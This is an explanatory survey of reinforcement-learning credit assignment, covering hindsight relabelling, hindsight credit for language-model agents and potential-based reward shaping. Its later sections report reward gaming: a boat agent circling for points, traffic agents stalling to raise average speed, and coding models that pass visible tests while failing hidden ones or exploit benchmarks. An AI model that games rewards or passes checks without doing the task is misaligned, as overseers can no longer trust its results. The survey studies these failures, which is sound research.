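HER needs a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is easy for goals like "key in the centre", which can be checked from a single state. It is harder for "carry the key without ever bumping into a wall", which depends on the whole trajectory, so designers would have to add a record of past bumps to the state. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends relabelling from reached states to other kinds of task, such as different trade-offs between several objectives. In its experiments, relabelling each trajectory with a few carefully chosen tasks worked better than relabelling it with many random ones, and helped even where rewards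 were already dense.

HER can also overestimate how often an action reaches a goal when the action's outcome is random. Suppose the room has a button that sends the robot to one of the 25 squares at random and leaves it stuck there. Pressing it reaches any particular square 4 per cent of the time. But each time the robot presses it, HER also stores a copy of the episode with the square it reached as the goal, so the button succeeds in every such copy. If half of the stored steps have substitute goals, the button seems to reach any given square in (4 + 100)/2 = 52 per cent of attempts.

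Blier and Ollivier proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (2021) that HER overestimates the value of an action like this one for every goal. In their tests, the agent learned to choose it every time. They also proved that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. This helps explain HER's success with simulated robots, whose movements usually involve little or no chance.

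*USHER* (2022) reweights the relabelled data to remove the bias and reports higher success rates in a range of random environments. Blier and Ollivier also propose unbiased algorithms, but these have noisier updates than HER and learn less efficiently in deterministic environments.

### Competence at goals nobody chose

Designers choose the original goals, but HER also trains the agent on many goals taken from its own behaviour. In the key task, the designers only want the key at the door, but after training with HER the robot might be able to take it to any square in the room. Someone who controlled the robot's goal input could then have it hide the key in a corner. To predict what such an agent will do, designers have to know which goals it might receive and who can set them.

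HER doesn't change the objective for a given goal. In a deterministic room, the correct action values for "key at the door" are still correct under its updates. The robot still gets no reward for protecting the vase, and if it breaks the vase on the way to the centre of the room, HER treats the episode as a success for that goal. Designers can prevent this by adding a vase penalty to the reward function, because HER then applies the penalty to every substitute goal as well.

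Training on many goals might also make some behaviour easier to predict. The CoinRun agents could ignore the coin because it was always at the end of the level. An agent whose goals vary has to use its goal input to get a high return, so it should be less likely to learn to head for one familiar place regardless of its goal. The robot-arm experiments didn't test this directly.

### How likely an action was in hindsight

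Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability of an action before the outcome was known with its probability given the outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define h(a | s, G) as the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that its return from there was G. The credit for the action in that episode is

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) × G.

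Suppose the robot is at the key's square and has just enough time left to succeed if it picks up the key now, which it does with probability 0.2. Every success from this state includes picking up the key now, so h = 1 and the action's credit in a successful episode is (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8. On the way back, suppose the robot is equally likely to go left or right round the vase and succeeds equally often either way. Going left is then as common in successes as it is overall, so h = π = 0.5 and its credit is 0. A basic policy gradient method would give both actions the full return of 1.

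The average of this credit over episodes equals the advantage. If the robot succeeds in half of the episodes where it picks up the key, the pick-up gets a credit of 0.8 in half of them and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4. The action value of picking up the key is 0.5 and the state value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the advantage is also 0.4.

The half-trained robot from the first section is a less extreme case. It picked up the key half the time, and succeeded in 60 per cent of those runs and 20 per cent of the runs where it stepped away. Three quarters of its successes therefore included the pick-up at that moment. The credit in a successful run is 1 − 0.5/0.75 = 0.33 for the pick-up and 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1 for stepping away. Multiplying each credit by that action's success rate gives advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, as before.

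Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that training with these credits changes the policy in the right direction on average if h is accurate. The agent uses h only to assign credit, whereas HER trains the agent to pursue the substitute goals. In the key task, the robot also learns nothing from failures with this form of hindsight credit, because their return is 0, so the method doesn't help it find its first success.

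### Learning from actions the agent didn't take

A second version of the method uses the states that follow an action instead of the total return. It multiplies each later reward by

h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s),

where s′ is the state in which the reward arrived. The ratio is 1 if the action made no difference to reaching s′, and greater than 1 if it made reaching s′ more likely. The agent can work this out for every available action, including those it didn't take in that episode.

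Harutyunyan and colleagues tested hindsight credit assignment on a chain of states where the agent could either move one step at a time or jump straight to the end. When the agent rarely took the shortcut, ordinary methods had few examples for estimating its value. The hindsight method could also use episodes in which the agent took the long way, because the shortcut would have led to the same final state, so the agent learned sooner to take the shortcut. Assigning credit by recency would be misleading here, since the shortcut is valuable even at the start of a long chain.

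Neither version was best in every setting. In a task where the first action decided the result and random rewards followed, the state-based version handled the noise best. The return-based version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn how the noise affected the return. When the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, only the return-based version kept its advantage.

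These were very small problems. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) tried the state-based method on Atari games, where a direct implementation hardly learned. The agent could learn little until the network that estimated h became useful, and errors in h could make the policy collapse in games with negative rewards, such as Pong. They started the estimate of h from the current policy, so that the network had to learn only the difference that the outcome made, and replaced the rewards with TD errors. The improved version beat a standard actor-critic method in many games where credit assignment was difficult, such as BeamRider.

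### Separating skill from luck

An agent can act badly and still succeed because of something outside its control. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with Megan, a partner she has never met. Alice makes mistakes, but Megan turns out to be very good and they win. An ordinary learning method would make all of Alice's actions more likely, including the mistakes.

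Suppose Alice's team wins 90 per cent of games with a strong partner and 10 per cent with a weak one, and both kinds are equally common. Before the game, her chance of winning is 50 per cent, so a win gives her actions an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the game, she knows that her partner, Megan, is strong, so she can compare the win with 90 per cent instead, which gives an advantage of only 0.1. Over many games, using the partner's strength in this way reduces the variance of the advantage estimates from 0.25 to 0.09.

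The correction can use only information that Alice's action did not affect. If it included the final score, the expected result would match the actual one and every advantage would be 0. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the added information is independent of the agent's action, given the state, the learning direction stays correct on average and the variance of the advantage estimates never rises. Designers can sometimes supply suitable information, such as another player's moves. Otherwise, the agent has to learn which parts of the later trajectory it can safely use.

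*Skill or Luck?* (2024) applies the same distinction to the return, splitting it into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part that came from chance. It uses this split to learn from episodes that a different policy collected.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests an agent that chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch and then continues for 100 steps. On the skill branch, a correct last action earns a reward of 1. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start decides whether the agent gets a slightly smaller reward. With discounting, the skill branch is worth about 0.91 and the luck branch about 0.45, but the luck reward arrives much sooner. Methods that can't carry credit across the delay choose the luck branch. Hindsight credit assignment also fails, because both branches end with the same observation and the agent can't tell from it which branch it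 took. When the researchers added heavy noise to the rewards, their counterfactual method outperformed all the others.

### A language model as its own judge

A language-model agent can write so many different actions that it is hard to train a separate network to estimate h. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and measures how likely the model would then be to write each action from the attempt. This step generates no new text and takes only 8.3 per cent of the training time.

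HCAPO divides this hindsight score by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt, whereas the exact method divides it by the action's original probability. Suppose three actions have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Their HCAPO ratios are about 1.13, 1.13 and 0.75. If the first action was routine, with an original probability of 0.9, its exact ratio would be 1. If the third was unusual, with an original probability of 0.2, its exact ratio would be 3. HCAPO would then give extra credit to the routine action but not to the unusual one, even though the unusual one mattered more.

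HCAPO limits the damage by adding its hindsight credit to the usual GRPO advantage and, in successful attempts, setting any negative hindsight credit to zero. The third action would therefore still get the same credit as under GRPO. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model reasons, and that prompts containing the outcome differ from those the agent normally sees.

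With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO completed 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks and 73.8 per cent of WebShop's shopping tasks, well ahead of GRPO on both. It only slightly outperformed GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, which scored 90.8 and 72.8 per cent. A version of HCAPO that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld.

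### Hindsight credit from success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating h altogether. If actions have no random effects and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s),

where Φ is the agent's probability of success from a state and s′ is the state that follows the action. When the half-trained robot picks up the key, its chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the pick-up's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75 given success. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of the ratio as the credit for the step, which makes it similar to RUDDER's change in the forecast.

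To estimate Φ, GraphHCA combines eight attempts at the same task into one graph and merges identical states. Successful end states have a value of 1 and failed ones a value of 0. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. For example, if attempts moved from a state to one with value 0.8 three times and to one with value 0 once, the original state's value is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. GraphHCA then compares the credits of actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

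A sensible step in a failed attempt can therefore get positive step credit if other attempts succeeded from the state it led to. But if all eight attempts fail, every state has a value of 0 and the agent learns nothing, as with GRPO. The calculation takes only 0.062 per cent of the running time.

The results depend on the training set-up as well as the method:

| Source | Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
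|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

On WebShop with the 7B model, GRPO did better in one paper than HCAPO did in the other, so comparisons between the two papers aren't reliable. Zhu and colleagues also compare GraphHCA with the basic version of HCAPO, but HCAPO with smoothed credit matched GraphHCA's ALFWorld score of 96.9 per cent. The comparison with GRPO within each paper is more informative, although Tan and colleagues took their GRPO results from earlier work. GraphHCA also solved 84.0 per cent of Sokoban puzzles, in which the agent sees images and has to push boxes into place, compared with 71.1 per cent for GRPO.

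GraphHCA values each state by its average continuation, which partly explains its results. When Zhu and colleagues used the best continuation instead, the 1.5B model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent. Averaging gives a higher value to states from which the agent usually succeeds than to states with a short route to success that the agent rarely takes.

### What hindsight credit does to behaviour

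Exact hindsight credit does not change the objective, and it could make accidental habits less common. Under GRPO, a first success that happens to break the vase makes the robot more likely to take that route again. With exact hindsight credit, a choice between two equally good routes gets a credit of 0 in every episode, not just on average. The robot's treatment of the vase should then stay closer to what it was before training, so designers could predict it from the robot's earlier behaviour. Training can still change that behaviour indirectly, because the same network parameters affect many choices.

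HCAPO and GraphHCA only partly provide this benefit, because they keep the GRPO advantage and its uniform credit. They can also introduce new preferences. If all eight attempts succeed, GRPO provides no learning signal, but GraphHCA can still favour quicker solutions because its estimates shrink by 5 per cent at each step. In the WebShop experiments, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of redundant actions, which they identify by low hindsight scores.

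Shorter attempts are probably an improvement for a shopping agent. But a model told that the purchase succeeded may give a low hindsight score to a step that checks the price or the returns policy. HCAPO would then give more credit to the other steps, and the agent may check less often.

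## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often know more about a task than its final reward includes. In the key task, for example, they know the robot must pick up the key before it can succeed. A shaping reward is an extra reward for this kind of progress, such as the bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key. With that bonus, a robot that never brought the key back scored higher than one that sometimes succeeded. Potential-based shaping can also give 0.5 for the pick-up, but the robot loses it again before the episode ends, so the shaping gives no policy an advantage over another.

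### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Designers assign each state a number, called its potential. At each step, the agent receives the original reward plus a shaping term F, which is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies are the same as before, whatever potentials the designers choose.

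To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of n steps:

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹ [γ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases, shaping shifts the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

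The same sum from any later state gives the shaped values:

q′(s, a) = q(s, a) − Φ(s) and v′(s) = v(s) − Φ(s).

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that these equations hold for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that every action's advantage is also unchanged.

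### Paying for the key and taking the payment back

In the key task with γ = 1, let the potential be 0.5 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of every episode. Picking up the key then adds 0.5 to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 0.5. The last step of a successful run gives 0.5, the original reward of 1 minus the lost potential of 0.5, so the total is still 1. If time runs out while the robot holds the key, the last step subtracts 0.5 and the total is 0.

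The table compares this with a plain bonus for every pick-up and with a potential that the designers forget to set to 0 at the end.

| Episode | Original reward | Plain bonus of 0.5 | Potential of 0.5 | Potential not zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the key to the door | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Holds the key until time runs out | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks up and drops the key six times | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

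With the plain bonus, the robot does best by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key until time runs out. With the potential, this loop earns nothing when γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the shaping rewards within a loop may not add up to exactly zero, but the discounted total for the episode is still −Φ(s₀), so looping can't raise it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. The standard example is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

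The last column shows why the potential has to be zero at the end. Without this condition, the shaping reward can misrank policies in the same way as the original bonus, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose the potential is 1.2 while the robot holds the key, and the designers set it to 0 at the door but not when time runs out. Holding the key until time runs out then earns 1.2, while success earns only 1.

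Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the condition also applies when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. They point out that even adding the same constant to every reward can violate it. An extra 0.1 per step makes a 20-step solution to the key task worth 3 and a 17-step solution worth 2.7, so the robot earns the most by delaying.

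### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change of this kind, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to worse policies unless the designers know something about the environment.

The argument is simplest when γ = 1. If a shaping reward isn't a difference of potentials, its total must differ between some two routes from one state to another. If the route with less shaping reward gives slightly more of the original reward, the shaping makes the agent prefer the wrong route, and designers who don't know the environment can't rule this out.

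Designers who do know it have more shaping rewards to choose from. The earlier penalty for pushing against a wall isn't a difference of potentials, but it meets the condition that Skalse and colleagues give in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* for keeping the best policies. Other shaping rewards can therefore leave the best policy unchanged, but the converse means they aren't guaranteed to do so in every environment.

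### A first guess about values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping does the same job as a better first guess. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, a TD method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action value. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). For the first agent, the error that drives each update is

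r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

For the second, it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same number. Given the same experience, the two agents' estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two agents behave identically under most common rules for choosing actions.

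In the key task, designers could therefore skip the shaping reward and start the robot with an estimate of 0.5 for every action it can take while holding the key. If the estimate is wrong, the robot will correct it through experience. Although potential-based shaping adds a reward, it acts more like a method of credit assignment, because it changes how the agent learns without changing what it is learning to do.

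The equivalence also shows which methods benefit from shaping. With one-step TD learning and all estimates starting at 0, the robot normally learns nothing until its first success, but shaping gives it a useful signal the first time it picks up the key, even if it then fails. GRPO in its usual form would gain nothing, because it compares the total rewards of whole episodes. Shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the total of every attempt in a group, and subtracting the group average removes it.

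Wiewiora extended the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces, but he proved it only for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so it doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. He also warned that a poor potential can slow learning badly, because in some tasks an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need exponentially many steps to find the goal.

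### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the best achievable value of each state. In the key task with γ = 1, this value is 1 while success is still possible and 0 once it isn't. The robot can waste three steps without penalty, but the fourth wasted step earns −1 immediately, whereas the original reward would not have reflected the mistake until the end. Every other step earns 0.

Designers rarely know these values, so they estimate them. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. In a second grid, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

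Even an ideal potential may not help if the agent's initial action values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko tested one on a 25 by 25 grid. The agent converged quickly when all action values started at 0, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

They also derived limits on the size of the potential. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 at every other step, and estimates start at 0, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. If holding the key had a potential of 1.5, the rewards in a successful run would still add up to 1, but the reward for the last step would be −0.5, so early in training the robot would learn to avoid the door.

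Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states can compensate for unsuitable initial estimates. However, it also creates a large reward or penalty for ending the episode, which can lead the agent to seek any ending or avoid them all. Discounting causes a smaller problem. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the robot loses 0.005 on every step it holds the key, even while carrying it towards the door.

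### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case. The shaping reward becomes

γ Φₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in use at step t. The sum still cancels, because the agent leaves each state with the same potential that it had on arrival.

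Learning from stored steps can break this pattern. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the guarantee fails if the training code uses the updated potential for the state the agent enters but the old one for the state it leaves. Recomputing both with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward at that moment, but each update then slightly changes the learning problem.

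A potential can also depend on the action, as Φ(s, a). This lets designers recommend particular actions, but the shaped value is then q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted can differ between actions. Suppose designers give the half-trained robot a potential of 0.5 for picking up the key and 0 for stepping away. The true action values are 0.6 and 0.2, but the shaped values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the robot would step away. To choose correctly, it has to add the potential back before comparing actions.

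### Advice in any form

Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a method from 2015, was supposed to let designers reward whatever they liked by converting their advice into a safe potential. It learns an action-dependent potential from the advice during training, so that the shaping reward eventually equals the advice. Its developers claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at 0.

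Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, not the initial one, so starting the potential at 0 doesn't remove the difference. They tested the method on a grid of four squares with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. When they corrected the method by adding back the current potential, the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than no advice.

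Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The advice influences which actions the agent chooses early in training, and this influence fades to zero. PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still worked when it was bad. However, Behboudian and colleagues made the influence fade faster for bad advice, and designers usually won't know in advance whether their advice is bad.

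Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PIES and two potential-based methods in a harder setting, Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None of the three did better than an ordinary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but their own method, ADOPS, did. ADOPS adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are best, and it can produce shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged but that no potential can produce. However, it uses the critic's estimates to decide when to adjust the bonus, so errors in those estimates can weaken its protection of the best policy.

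### Potentials from vision-language models

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) obtains potentials from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The researchers gave a model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from a simulated robot's attempts, and asked which image in each pair showed more progress. They trained a second network to learn a score from the answers, limited the score to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and used it as the potential.

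On five tasks, they compared the method with the original sparse reward, a dense reward written by people, and a version that added the learned score directly to the sparse reward. Learning was faster with the potential than with the sparse reward in all five. Adding the score directly worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three, where errors in the model's answers encouraged the wrong behaviour. In a task where the robot had to press a button, the potential outperformed the dense reward, although only 59 per cent of the model's answers were right.

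In two further tasks, the model's answers were no better than chance, and the potential helped only slightly. The researchers then replaced the model with a program designed to give wrong answers. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent learned to open a door. The theorem would suggest this result, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent with a neural network will recover from a bad potential. Most comparisons used only five runs per method, and learning was slower and less reliable in the more realistic kitchen tasks.

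### The vase and the refund

Suppose the designers try to protect the vase with a potential that falls by 0.1 when the vase breaks. The robot loses 0.1 then, but gets it back when the episode ends and the potential returns to 0, so all the quickest solutions still total 1. If the designers leave out the final 0.1, the penalty becomes permanent and only the solutions that spare the vase remain best. But the reward is then no longer potential-based, so the general guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged no longer applies.

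Any shaping reward that keeps exactly the same set of best policies has to keep them all equally good, so it can't favour one over another. Forbes and colleagues make equal goodness an explicit condition of ADOPS, even though ADOPS isn't limited to potential-based shaping. A shaping reward that does favour some of the best policies over others has changed the objective.

Designers might accept a weaker condition, that every best policy under the new reward was also best under the old one. The vase penalty meets this condition in the key task, but only because some of the quickest routes avoid the vase. In the room with several vases, where the robot can't succeed without breaking at least one, a penalty of 2 per vase would make leaving the key where it is the best policy. Designers would have to know the room well enough to rule this out, but they don't need that knowledge to use a potential,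 because it leaves the best policies unchanged in any room.

In theory, potential-based shaping makes trained behaviour neither more nor less predictable. Anything designers could conclude about the best policies from the original reward still holds, and they learn nothing new about which route the robot will take. This remains true when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount, so the ideal result of training gives each route the same probability as it would without shaping.

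### What safe shaping does in practice

Real training stops before it reaches the ideal result, and a potential can affect where it stops. Suppose designers give squares along the walls a slightly higher potential than the others. Wiewiora's equivalence means this is like starting the robot with higher value estimates for those squares, so it will probably explore them first. If it first succeeds by following the walls, it may keep to them and leave the vase intact, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

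Bahrpeyma makes the same point about potentials that change during training, which can preserve the best policies and still alter how the agent behaves at any given stage. There is also some evidence from training several agents together. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the earlier proofs to this case, showing that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Even so, Devlin and Kudenko reported in 2012 that shaping can significantly improve how well the agents perform together at the end of training.

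Shaping may have its largest effect on whether the agent learns the task at all. In many of the vision-language runs with only the sparse reward, the agent never reached the goal by chance, so it earned nothing throughout training. The best policies were the same with and without the potential, but in those runs the agent never learned anything close to them.

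## How designer-added rewards are gamed

Designers often add a bonus without the matching penalty that makes potential-based shaping safe. The agent may then get more reward by collecting the bonus, sometimes repeatedly, than by doing the task. In other cases, designers reward something that usually, but not always, accompanies success, or reward a useful step as if it were the goal.

### Six pick-ups and no delivery

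With the plain bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up, a robot that finishes the key task directly earns 1.5, while one that spends its last 12 steps picking up and dropping the key earns 3.0. A robot that picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again before carrying it back still finishes the task, in 19 steps, and earns 2.0, more than it would by finishing directly.

A smaller bonus only partly fixes this. Carrying the key back takes 8 moves, and in that time the robot could pick up the key four more times. With γ = 1, delivering the key is the best policy only if four bonuses total less than the final reward of 1, so each must be below 0.25. If the bonus is 0.2 and the time limit is 100 steps instead of 20, the best policy picks up the key 42 times and then delivers it with one step to spare, for a total reward of 9.4. Designers who checked only whether the key arrived would miss the repeated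 pickups.

The loop is easy to predict by working out the best policy for the whole episode. With the bonus of 0.5, every best policy takes one of the 70 shortest routes to the key and then repeats the same loop, so the robot's behaviour is more tightly determined than under the original reward. Designers can still miss the loop because they tend to judge a bonus one action at a time, and picking up the key is a good action on its own.

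### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

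Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it rides towards a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for riding away. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then back again, which earns about 60 points. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than it would for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling. Subtracting one point for each metre ridden away from the goal would reduce the total for each lap to zero.

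Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to collect bonuses without finishing. With their discount factor of 0.99, a bonus on every second step is worth about 50 in total, so the agent has no reason to finish unless the reward for reaching the goal is at least about that large.

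The same kind of bonus did less harm in a second experiment, where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for as long as possible. The agent got a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and it could keep collecting this bonus while keeping the pole up. However, Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonuses, so the best way to balance the pole no longer earned the most reward.

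OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought it was an excellent racer.

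DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But those points came from the game's existing score, not from OpenAI, which used the score because it assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations, or perhaps a very small amount of human feedback, might have prevented the circling.

### When a good measure stops working

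An agent can also game a reward without any loop, by raising the measure in a way the designers did not have in mind. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with simulated traffic in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The true objective was short journeys, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge onto a motorway, slowing the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

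Stopping can produce a higher reward than merging when the reward is average speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 19 cars on the motorway slow from 25 to 22 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 20. The average speed of the 20 cars is then 21.9 metres per second. If that one car stops instead, its passengers never arrive, but the other cars stay at 25 and the average is 23.75.

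Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four environments (traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game). Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured traffic only near the merge. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those the drop was sudden. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have made the wrong forecast for the larger ones. Checking the correlation between the faulty and true rewards would not have reliably revealed the problem either, because it was strong in most cases.

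The other four faulty rewards did not cause this decline. In the Atari game, for example, one of these rewards encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points in the game. Even so, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

These experiments used small networks, and later work on language models has not found a simple link between capability and reward hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8 per cent at the end of training, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for three models with 7 to 8 billion. But *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that more capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked programming problems less often, though it does not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder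 problems.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but none closed it.

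The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues use the gap to measure reward hacking, but an honest attempt with bugs would also produce a gap. Some of the advantage of stronger models may therefore come from writing fewer bugs.

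Exploit rates depend on training as well as capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites rates on one benchmark of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. It calls this comparison suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) considers its own comparison involving R1-Zero strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking on identical tasks.

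More capable agents are better both at finding exploits and at doing the task properly, so the evidence may be mixed because tasks differ in which of these is harder. The sudden changes did reappear in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied rewards with known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. After a certain training step, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one fell or levelled off. That step varied substantially, and in two settings hacking never appeared, possibly because the models rarely produced the behaviour that the bias favoured.

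### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

A bonus can pay for something that is useful only because of what comes next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mistake in an environment with three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
- Next comes the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
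- The terminal goal has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every visit to each of the other two. Its average reward is (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers then try to encourage progress by changing the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to +1. Moving on now earns 101/102, or about 0.99 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, and its average under the original reward is −1, the lowest possible.

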